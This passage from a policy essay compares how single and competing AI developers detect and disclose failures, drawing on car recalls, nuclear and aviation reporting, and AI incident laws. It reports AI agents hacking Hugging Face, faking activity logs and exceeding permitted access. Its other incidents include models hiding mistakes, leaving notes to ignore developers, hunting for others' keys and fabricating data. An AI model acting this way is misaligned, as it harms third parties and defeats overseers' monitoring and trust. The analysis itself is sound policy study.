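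A motive to delay a recall doesn't prove that a firm delayed it. Roddel (2021), in *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties*, describes the delays as possibly unconscious and notes that the American car regulator does not require firms to report when they first learned of a defect. Without those dates, a recall held back for a month looks the same as one announced the day after the firm found the defect.

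Some of the clustering would have occurred by chance. The 3,117 recalls amount to about 65 a year, or about six every 34 days at a steady pace, and a typical cluster has 7.6 following recalls, which is not many more. This check is rough because the rate of recalls changed over the 48 years, but it means the case for herding depends more on the statistical model and the share prices than on the size of the clusters. A Hawkes process can also make recalls with a common cause look like imitation, for example if several manufacturers bought a faulty part from the same supplier or if the regulator questioned them all in the same month.

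A rival's recall may also lead engineers to check their own cars and find a similar fault. Clustering would then be a sign of faster detection, as premise 3 predicts. But recalls in a cluster don't always involve the same defect. In an example Roddel quotes from the study, Ford recalled cars for leaky fuel tank valves in August 2017, and within days Honda recalled cars for a fuel tank problem and Chrysler for an oil hose problem. Ford's announcement might have prompted Honda to check its tanks, but it gave Chrysler little reason to check its oil hoses. When the defects are unrelated, chance and delay are more likely explanations for the clustering.

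Herding probably explains only short delays. Clusters of recalls were an average of 16 days apart, so a car maker that wanted to announce a recall alongside others could usually do so within weeks. General Motors knew about a faulty ignition switch associated with 124 deaths for years before recalling the cars, and many clusters passed in that time. AI developers might have to wait longer to disclose a failure alongside others, because there are few developers and they disclose serious failures less often than car makers announce recalls.

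The disclosures of summer 2026 also came in a cluster. The innocent explanation fits Anthropic well, since OpenAI's announcement prompted its search. Google's case is harder to explain this way if Willison is right that Google knew of it in July, because Google announced nothing until 18 September.

A monopolist can't disclose a failure alongside similar disclosures from competitors, so each of its failures gets news coverage on its own. That could make it more reluctant to disclose, but its investors also have less to fear because customers can't switch to a competitor.

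### Less time to look

A developer that releases models quickly may never find failures that it would otherwise have to disclose or hide. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI gave some testers less than a week with its o3 model before the planned release, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that it took two months of testing to find some dangerous capabilities. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation.

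If testers need 60 days on average to find a failure, and have the same chance of finding it each day until they do, they have a 95% chance of finding it within six months and an 11% chance within a week. To have a 95% chance within a week, they would have to search about 26 times as fast. This is possible for failures that show up in conversation, because automated auditors can run thousands of conversations a day, but it is less plausible for failures that a person has to think of before anyone can test for them.

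In the simple model of detection times, five developers first detect a failure sooner than one unless competition removes at least 80% of all testing. Cutting testing time from six months to a week removes 96% of it. If effort fell as much as time did, and competition caused all of the fall, five developers would no longer have an advantage. Both conditions are uncertain, because testers may now do more each day, and a monopolist would also want to start earning money from a finished model.

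*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed makes a firm more likely to build AGI first, while safety work lowers the risk of a catastrophe. In this model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. This is close to the comparison that matters for detection because it holds the industry's total resources fixed.

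In the model, firms also expect to gain from achieving AGI only if there are fewer of them than a critical number. Above that number they expect a loss but race anyway. As Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it was in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources can make AGI safer when the number of firms is below the critical number, because firms spend part of the resources on safety, but makes AGI more dangerous when it is above.

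Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached a different result about numbers in an earlier model of his own. Developers choose how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make a developer more likely to win, but the risk of catastrophe depends only on whichever developer is loosest. A single developer chooses a safer level than competitors do, and two competitors are the most reckless if they value winning much less than they fear a catastrophe. Each developer's benefit from loosening its restrictions slightly is proportional to

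(N − 1) / N²

where N is the number of developers. This is 0.25 for two developers, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. A small advantage is less likely to decide the winner when there are many competitors, so each has less to gain from taking a risk.

In both models, one developer is safer than two, but they differ on whether five are more dangerous than two. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) also find one safer than two in *Racing to Ruin*, which studies two firms that each decide when to stop developing a technology. Both may prefer to stop together while neither wants to stop first. They develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist would. How much further they go is limited if each sees immediately when the other stops, but if that news travels slowly, they may keep going until disaster occurs.

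Fudenberg and Koh quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in January 2026 that he would prefer a pause if every competitor paused too, but that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Evaluators who work inside several companies might help, since they could confirm, without revealing a company's secrets, that it had paused.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives an illustrative example in which three competing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power goes to research. Most of the danger comes late in this progression, and racing developers get through the second half in about three months, so testers have little time with each new level of ability.

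These figures rest on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts about AI, not on measurements. Gan also holds safety effort fixed, so the model shows only that competitors leave themselves fewer months for testing, not that they test less per month. If all developers published their research findings at once, however, the race would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead. These findings concern methods for making models more capable, which developers guard at least as closely as news of failures.

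Competition doesn't always lead to early release. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) analyzes two firms that each choose between releasing an AI model now and testing it first. A release reveals whether the model is safe and, if the rival's model is similar, gives some evidence about that one too. A firm may therefore hold back and let its rival take the risk. But similarity also makes a rush to release more likely. A firm gains most from going first when both models turn out to be safe, because only then would waiting have lost it customers to the rival, and similar models are more likely to both be safe. Developers with similar models may therefore test for less time as well as miss the same failures.

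All five models assume that developers gain a lot by arriving first or being ahead, and none measures how long it takes to find a failure. They give reason to expect less testing when a second developer enters the race, but their predictions conflict on the effect of a fifth developer.

### Safeguards that depend on a rival's

Some developers have policies that let them relax their safeguards if a competitor's are weaker. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of these referred, explicitly or implicitly, to how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. The six belonged to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

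Anthropic said in its framework that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then also argue for regulation in the United States. OpenAI's framework allowed a similar adjustment only if it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any such change publicly and to remain more protective than the other developer. Microsoft and Amazon mentioned only comparisons with other available tools or models, and Google DeepMind had removed its broadest clause in September 2025.

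The rationale for these clauses is that a strict safeguard achieves little if criminals can get the same help from a rival's model. Williams and colleagues object that this doesn't apply to accidents, which increase with the number of users. If a developer with 10 million users drops a protection for people in a mental health crisis, and one with 500 million follows, 51 times as many people are exposed as before. A developer might also misjudge a rival's safeguards, since it can't see all of them from outside. And if several developers have such clauses, one company's lapse could lead all of them to lower protections at the same time.

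These clauses give a developer a reason to test its rivals' models, because it needs evidence that a rival's safeguards are weaker to use one. OpenAI promised to share information supporting its claim if it used such a clause. This could lead to more cross-firm testing. But the developer would be looking for gaps in a rival's safeguards to justify similar gaps in its own, so a failure could be detected sooner and also become more common. A monopolist could not use such a clause because it would have no competitor to cite.

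### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Competitive pressure does not always prevail. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and went beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing.

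OpenAI had other delays that year. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that an earlier Astra model had critical hacking abilities. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Later that month it announced that it had paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach (Fortune, 2026).

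A developer in a close race therefore looked for dangerous behaviour, found it before release and gave up a planned product. This is consistent with the racing models, which predict that competition reduces caution without eliminating it. The loss to OpenAI was also limited, because it had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market by mid-November.

The decision is weaker evidence for premise 4. OpenAI confirmed it only after the Wall Street Journal reported it earlier the same day, so nobody can tell whether the company would have explained the cancellation without the leak. Rivals could learn from Jain's description what kind of behaviour to look for, but not how to reproduce it. OpenAI also had reasons for caution that had little to do with competitors. Its agents had attacked another company two months before, and a second incident could have brought heavier consequences. A monopolist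 that had just caused a public scandal might have made the same decision.

Anthropic did not immediately follow OpenAI's example when OpenAI announced its August pause. It had just insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect competitors to slow down when one firm convincingly commits to caution, while Gan expects them to slow down only partly. A two-week pause is hardly a commitment, so the episode doesn't test either prediction well. In September, the heads of both companies joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development, according to a photo caption in The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

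### A single developer

A single developer avoids several of these pressures because it has no rival to take its customers or rush its testing. If the racing models' common result holds, it would release later than two competitors would.

A monopolist may release a model later than competing developers would and still release it too early. Choi and colleagues show that a monopolist chooses the right release date for society only if it pays for the same share of the harms as it keeps of the benefits. For example, a monopolist that would pay for a tenth of the damage from an unsafe model, but keep half of the benefits from a safe one, will tend to release too early because it takes less of the harm into account than of the benefit.

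A monopolist also has no rival to expose what it hides, and fewer people outside the company would know what to look for. In a plural industry, some of those people are former employees. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, publicly criticised the company's safety culture when he resigned in May 2024, then joined Anthropic the same month. An employee of the only leading developer would have to give up the field's most advanced work to speak as freely.

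A monopolist has a strong reason to hide failures, because it is the regulator's obvious target after any failure and an order to halt its only model would stop its whole business. However, a government that relies on a single supplier may hesitate to issue such an order. A monopolist that expects this leniency has less to fear from disclosing failures, but also less reason to fix them.

NASA was the only organisation that flew the space shuttle, and it held all the records. On 16 January 2003, during the launch of the shuttle *Columbia*, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the shuttle's left wing. The wing failed as the shuttle was returning to Earth on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, found that foam had come off in 65 of the 79 flights with usable images. It had come off the same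 part of the tank on at least six earlier flights.

NASA's design rules did not allow for such debris. But because earlier shuttles had returned safely, managers came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance matter. During *Columbia*'s flight, staff made three separate requests for images of the wing, and managers let none go ahead. According to the board, engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when the programme should have had to prove that it was safe. Safety staff also depended on the shuttle programme for their funding.

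NASA recorded the foam losses and discussed them, so this was mostly a failure to recognise a danger rather than an attempt to hide one. It is evidence that an organisation can have all the logs and still miss the pattern in them. It also shows that a monopolist can rush its work. NASA had set itself a deadline of 19 February 2004 for a stage of the International Space Station, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to the date. The board found that the schedule had influenced their decisions.

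It is unclear whether a rival would have helped. Another operator with a similar tank might have judged foam strikes differently, and NASA's engineers could have cited its decisions. But competitors can also get used to warning signs. Two weeks before OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face, the company's staff let a hacking evaluation continue after an alarm that its rivals could not see.

### A few developers acting together

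A small group of developers could also agree not to outdo each other on safety. German car makers did something similar with diesel exhaust. On 8 July 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen's group and BMW a total of about €875 million for colluding with Daimler between 2009 and 2014. The companies could all clean their exhaust better than the law required, but they agreed on tank sizes for AdBlue, a fluid that removes nitrogen oxides, and assured each other that none would use the technology to its full potential.

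The car industry had many companies, yet for five years customers could not learn from one company's cars how much cleaner another's might have been. AI developers could do the same by agreeing on a short list of tests that all their models already pass. They would not need to hide any results, because nobody would run the tests their models might fail.

The cartel broke down because Daimler had more to gain by exposing it. Daimler revealed it to the Commission and escaped a fine of about €727 million, under rules that grant immunity to the first member to come forward. The second gets only a reduction, as Volkswagen did, so members have a reason to confess quickly. These rules would not affect a single developer that made the same choice, because it would have broken no agreement and would have no partner to report it.

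The case concerned how well the companies cleaned exhaust, and the Commission did not accuse them of jointly cheating on emissions tests. Volkswagen had cheated on its own, with software that recognised when a car was being tested. Rival car makers could have bought and tested Volkswagen's diesels, but it was university researchers working with a nonprofit who measured the excess emissions on the road and set off the investigation.

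The decision also offers some reassurance to AI companies that worry about competition law. The Commission told the car makers that it did not object to some forms of cooperation, including common quality standards for AdBlue and joint work on the software that doses it. It objected to an agreement that limited how well each company would perform. By analogy, developers take less legal risk by warning each other about a failure than by agreeing how hard to look for one.

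## Incident-sharing rules and what they change

Incident-sharing rules can weaken a developer's reasons for hiding a failure, either by requiring the developer to report it or by protecting developers that do. They can also ensure that the report reaches other companies. The American nuclear and airline industries adopted such rules after accidents involving dangers that one company had already encountered but another had not learned about.

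### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio lost the supply of water that carried heat away from its reactor. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened as intended, but it stuck open and coolant kept escaping. The crew stopped the leak before it damaged the reactor. Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, describes the event in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. The accident at Three Mile Island started almost exactly the same way 18 months later.

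Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. On 28 March 1979 its relief valve also stuck open, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the core melted. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, such valves had failed in eleven other cases, but the industry had not shared this experience. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox had warned that operators needed more precise instructions, but the company did not act.

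The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had disclosed the Davis-Besse failure, but in a form that did not help the operators at Three Mile Island recognise it. Devanney's *TMI Lessons* recounts that Three Mile Island's utility sued the NRC for four billion dollars for failing to tell it about the earlier event, and lost because the NRC had listed the event in a routine monthly report to every plant. At Three Mile Island, analysts without nuclear backgrounds sorted such reports, which could take months to reach the training staff.

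After the accident, the nuclear companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that they fund. It started work in December 1979, and one of its two main goals was to gather and analyse operating experience from all nuclear plants and pass it on quickly, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *We Need an INPO for Wildfires*.

The NRC's *Use of INPO See-in Program* (1982) explains why a central office was needed to screen event reports. American plants alone produced several thousand a year, too many for each utility to screen well. If 40 utilities each screened 3,000 reports, they would do 120,000 screenings in total, while INPO needed to do only 3,000. INPO picked out the significant events, and each utility then had to check whether they applied to its own plant. The NRC warned that the system would reach its full potential only if every utility supplied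 reports and acted on the results.

Central screening also has a drawback. If INPO's analysts overlook an event, every utility that relies on them may overlook it too, whereas forty separate screenings would be wasteful but give forty chances to notice it.

Utilities have financial reasons to take INPO seriously, because insurers use its ratings to set premiums and investors use them to judge utility shares. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which the industry founded after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, has less influence. WANO's *Significant Operating Experience Reports (SOERs)* describes recommendations that WANO expects members to carry out, and visiting teams check whether they have. But according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, WANO has no real authority and mainly shares information, which is necessary but not enough.

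INPO has a good reputation, and the operating performance of American plants improved greatly after its creation. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. INPO's reputation also does not rest on any measurement of how long news of a fault took to reach other plants before and after 1979.

Chernobyl suggests that a single owner would not necessarily have learned faster. The Soviet state ran all its own reactors and had no competitors to hide failures from. Events at the Leningrad plant in 1975 and the Ignalina plant in 1983 had exposed the design problems behind the disaster. International safety advisers later found that the Soviet authorities had not reviewed this information adequately, and that the designers and operators who received it had essentially ignored it.

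### Confidential reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous instruction from air traffic control and descended too soon. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and barely missed the mountain, according to Connell's *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*. That airline, United, warned all its own pilots but, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*, had no way of sharing the warning with TWA.

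This case shows how a plural industry can fail. One airline detected the danger quickly, but the industry as a whole did so only after the crash. If United and TWA had been one airline, the same warning would presumably have reached both crews.

In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a programme for reporting such near misses. Few pilots and controllers used it, because they distrusted the agency that could punish them. In 1976 the FAA handed the work to the space agency NASA, which had no power over pilots' licences. The new programme was called the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

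*The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes how pilots and controllers reported incidents to NASA. NASA forwarded reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities, with the reporter's name. For all other reports, an analyst could phone the reporter for more detail before removing anything that identified them. NASA aimed to finish this within 72 hours of receiving the report. It searched the resulting database for patterns and sent alerts about urgent hazards. In return, the FAA agreed not to discipline the people involved, except in cases such as gross negligence.

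One pilot reported that controllers at Las Vegas had cleared him to descend to 3,500 feet, although he later learned that the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800 feet. It was the second report of its kind, and neither pilot could have known that someone else had met the same danger. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures.

In its first three months, ASRS received 1,464 reports and produced 130 alerts, about one for every 11 reports, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. The FAA and others replied to 108 of the alerts. Reports led to warnings, but nobody can count the accidents that the warnings prevented. ASRS also has no power to demand repairs. In 1979, an advisory committee found that ASRS had brought tangible safety benefits but had not yet caused significant changes in aviation's organisations.

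Two episodes help separate the effect of immunity from the effect of having an independent body receive reports. From 1968 to 1971, the FAA ran a scheme for reporting near collisions. When it withdrew immunity after about a year, reports fell so sharply that it abandoned the scheme. In 1975, the FAA offered to waive discipline but received few reports until NASA took over, when the number rose about tenfold. Immunity seems to have been necessary, but it worked only when someone other than the enforcer received the reports.

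In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to end immunity, complaining that it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in two years, while 324 had gone ahead. He also said that one airline gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have broken a rule. Congressman John Burton replied that the FAA had lost 28% of the blocked cases because it failed to check with NASA in time.

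Under the compromise, the FAA could still record a violation, but it would not punish a person who had reported it promptly. Only the reporter was protected. Under the later terms, described in Dyer's *Aviation Safety and Reporting System (ASRS) in Jeopardy*, a pilot must report within 10 days, the violation must be neither deliberate nor criminal, and the protection applies once every five years. Reports still grew to about 32,000 a year, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, so reporting could grow without complete immunity.

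### Pooled airline data

Individual reports reveal only what someone noticed. In 2007 the FAA and seven airlines began combining their records in a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which now has more than 220 operators. These include flight recorder data as well as staff reports. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* states that the records cover operators responsible for 99% of American commercial airline operations.

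*FAA ASIAS System Report* (2013) describes how the nonprofit MITRE Corporation keeps each airline's raw data confidential, including from rival airlines, and calculates the combined results. An airline can compare its own safety figures with the industry average. This preserves some of the benefit of comparing companies, which analysts lose when they delete names. ASRS gave up that benefit in 1976, when the FAA won the support of aviation organisations by agreeing to leave airlines' names and aircraft models out of the database.

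Anonymity would be harder to preserve among AI developers because there are so few of them. Suppose two developers are told that their agents leave the test environment in an average of three runs per million. If the first developer's rate is two, it can work out that the other's is four. With five developers, each could work out only the average of the other four. A neutral body could still search the combined data for patterns, but the published results would often reveal whose model had failed.

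In 2014, airlines and the FAA adopted the first safety measures based entirely on pooled data, without a prior accident or incident, according to ASIAS, the program that pools the data. The data had shown aircraft straying from their planned departure routes. This case is the best evidence that pooling can speed up first detection. ASIAS did not cause the 83% fall in the fatal accident rate on American commercial flights that advocates of data sharing often cite, because that fall had already happened by 2007.

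Pooling data does not ensure that anyone understands it. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, later found that helicopters and commercial aircraft had come close to each other near the airport 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024, or about 13 times a day. FlightGlobal quotes NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy as saying the figures came from a voluntary reporting system that the Federal Aviation Administration "could have used any time".

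Homendy (2026) adds in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that several reporting systems contained accounts of close calls, and some described the same problems investigators later found. According to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, the FAA mostly reviewed these events one at a time and asked whether someone had broken a rule. An investigator told the board that staff feared retaliation and managers often discouraged reporting because it made the facility look bad. Rules that bring thousands of near misses into one database can still leave a hazard undetected.

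### Which rules speed up which stage

Only some reporting rules help to warn rivals. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) identifies seven design choices through a literature review, then examines nine cases in safety-critical industries. The choices each affect a different part of detection, and they include who reports and to whom, whether near misses count, whether reporting is compulsory, and what happens after a report.

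| Rule | Stage it mainly speeds up | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses count as well as harm | First detection | Analysts can find a hazard before it hurts anyone |
| Staff have confidentiality and immunity | First detection | People report mistakes that nobody else saw |
| Companies pool their data | First detection | Rare events form a pattern sooner |
| Companies must report by a deadline | Disclosure | They can't wait for a convenient moment |
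| Someone passes the lessons to rivals | Industry-wide detection | Others know what to look for |
| Someone checks that companies act | Repair | A warning alone may change nothing |

Compulsory reporting works best for events that leave evidence, such as a crash, because a company that hides one risks exposure. Voluntary reporting suits mistakes that only one person knows about. No regulator could have ordered the United crew to report a misunderstanding it had never heard of. The two can coexist, as they do in aviation.

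Who receives incident reports also matters. A regulator can order repairs, but people tell it less than they tell a neutral body. In aviation, NASA collects candid accounts and the FAA decides what to change.

Most of these rules would also help a single developer, by showing outsiders what its own staff have missed or tolerated. The rule about passing on lessons is the only one with no use in an industry with one developer, and it adds the most to the case for having several. In the simple model of detection times, five developers had to publish about 45% of their encounters in a usable form to detect failures faster than a single developer. A rule that raised the share from below that level to well above it could make the five developers faster, even if none of them changed how they test.

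### Reporting laws for AI

California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. According to LexBlog, these reports are exempt from public records law, so the public may never see them. From 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary that combines the incidents without naming companies.

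The law covers few kinds of incident. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes them as incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, also lists dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model, if it happens outside an evaluation.

Under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). The law defines a large developer as one with revenue of more than $500 million a year, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of the developer's annual revenue. The law also protects employees who report a serious danger from their company's work. A requirement for independent audits from 2030 was dropped during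 negotiations, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes a similar approach, as the law firm O'Melveny observed before the governor signed it in December 2025. When the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, it will give large developers only 72 hours to report an incident to the state.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, and to national authorities where appropriate. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines for these reports. A provider should make its first report within 2 days of learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious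 harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta declined.

| Rules | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death, injury, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception outside an evaluation | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority in an emergency |
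| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents, on an approach similar to California's | 72 hours | New York State |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days under the code | The EU's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |

In each case the developer reports to a government. None of these rules requires it to warn other developers.

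### The laws and the Hugging Face breach

California's law had an early test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been injured. The agents did behave deceptively by faking parts of their own activity logs, but this happened during an evaluation.

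That exclusion may not cover OpenAI's test, because the statute excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it and the test measured hacking skill. But to qualify, the deception would also have had to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

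OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the research organisation GovAI. But EU rules do not require an outside investigation, and developers do not have to share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

A stricter law might not have made OpenAI admit the breach any sooner. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July and told the public the next day, while California's deadline would have allowed it until 4 August. But a law that covered near misses inside the company could have given earlier warning by requiring OpenAI to report three of them before or during the attack, which began on 11 July.

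| Early sign at OpenAI | Report due after 15 days | Report due after 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May: agents use the internet without permission | 10 June | 31 May |
| 27 June: monitoring tool raises an alert | 12 July | 2 July |
| 5 July: responders find that agents control an internal service | 20 July | 10 July |

Under a 15-day deadline, only the first report would have been due before the attack, but under a 5-day deadline all three would have been. This assumes that staff recognised each event as reportable, which is doubtful because the staff on call in June advised that the evaluation could continue. An official would also have had to understand the report and act on it.

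Anthropic searched its own records because OpenAI spoke publicly. If OpenAI had instead sent California a confidential report, however complete, Anthropic and other rivals would have learned of it only if the state passed it on. A yearly summary would have been far too slow for a case like TWA's, where a warning had only six weeks to reach the crew.

### GovAI's recommendations

Kara argues that the existing regimes don't reliably ensure that developers report such incidents, that outsiders investigate them, or that the industry learns from them. The brief makes seven recommendations to lawmakers:

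1. Extend compulsory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an AI agent to its source.
5. Specify what data developers must keep.
6. Encourage candid, early reports by trying out safe harbours, which protect companies that report from some legal consequences.
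7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and ensure that lessons reach the whole industry.

The first two would close the gaps that kept the Hugging Face breach outside California's law. But near misses need a careful definition. Agents across the industry probably try to reach forbidden websites many times a day, and if officials received every case, they could end up like the FAA, with thousands of records and no one looking for the pattern.

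Independent investigators could ask questions that a company would rather avoid. OpenAI chose to let METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, investigate. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how it had handled the incident, so they could explain what the agents did but not why the company took so long to react.

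A reliable identifier might have eliminated most of the four-day delay between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's discovery that the agents were its own. The recommendation on tracing agents is more useful in an industry with several developers, because a victim has less need to trace an agent when only one developer could be responsible.

Rules on keeping data can also help developers find past incidents. Anthropic could find incidents from January and April because it still had the transcripts. A developer that deleted its logs after 30 days would have found neither by July, whatever its rivals disclosed.

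The seventh recommendation bears most directly on industry-wide detection. It is also the most demanding for companies, because lessons detailed enough to help a rival may reveal how a model works. INPO's experience suggests a partial solution: a central body reads the full reports and sends other companies only what they need to check their own systems.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. After the breach, it asked the state to strengthen SB 53, including its protections for cybersecurity throughout a model's development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A company that already discloses its failures has a commercial reason to want its competitors to be required to do the same.

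### Voluntary disclosure by developers

Leading developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, already have a private agreement to warn each other, arranged by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which they belong. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), they can share information about flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The agreement covers only risks to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

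The institute found it unclear how the members use the agreement, and the events of July 2026 give some reason to doubt that they use it to warn each other privately. Agents that hack other companies seem to fall within its scope, yet Anthropic attributes its search to OpenAI's public announcement, not to any private warning. The members may have exchanged other warnings that never became public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* calls for timely notice of information that recipients can act on.

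On 16 September, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed six more incidents, described in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). An unreleased model wrote summaries for its own later use, and OpenAI found 27 that contained instructions to ignore developers' messages. Another model searched public code for other people's access keys, then made up earnings data when it couldn't find the real figures. Models in separate training runs used an internal software store as a message board. In other cases, models hid their mistakes or uploaded files to public websites.

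Rivals can learn from these descriptions where to look. A developer whose agents summarise their own work can search the summaries for similar instructions, which it might never otherwise have thought to do. But the earliest incident dated from October 2025, so rivals did not hear of it for about 11 months.

OpenAI also announced a procedure that should shorten such delays. Any employee can flag a case, and staff can appeal to senior leaders if they think the company is wrong to withhold one. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within 6 business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Either target would have been quick enough to warn a rival in TWA's position.

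The targets do not apply to complex incidents involving other companies, which may matter most and go on a slower track. Legal or security obligations can also delay the details. OpenAI decides which events count. According to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, before OpenAI had disclosed the incident. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no common standard for disclosure.

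A voluntary policy can raise the share of failures that one developer publishes without changing the share its rivals publish. If OpenAI published 90% of its failures and four competitors each published 20% of theirs, the average would be 34%, which is below the break-even rate in the simple model. OpenAI would also look less safe than companies that disclosed less, unless customers understood why it had more published incidents.

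### A standards body and competition law

The Information reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* that the three companies hope to launch their planned standards body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It also reports that they began discussing it before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called in September for companies to coordinate on testing and audits.

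INPO is the obvious precedent, since it is also private and industry-funded. But INPO works alongside the NRC, a government regulator that can shut down a reactor, and insurers and investors use INPO's ratings. The plan for the AI body includes no government oversight, and a developer that ignored its findings might face only criticism. The NRC also considered it essential that every utility take part in INPO's reporting system. An AI body with three members would leave out Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers, whose models may have the same failures.

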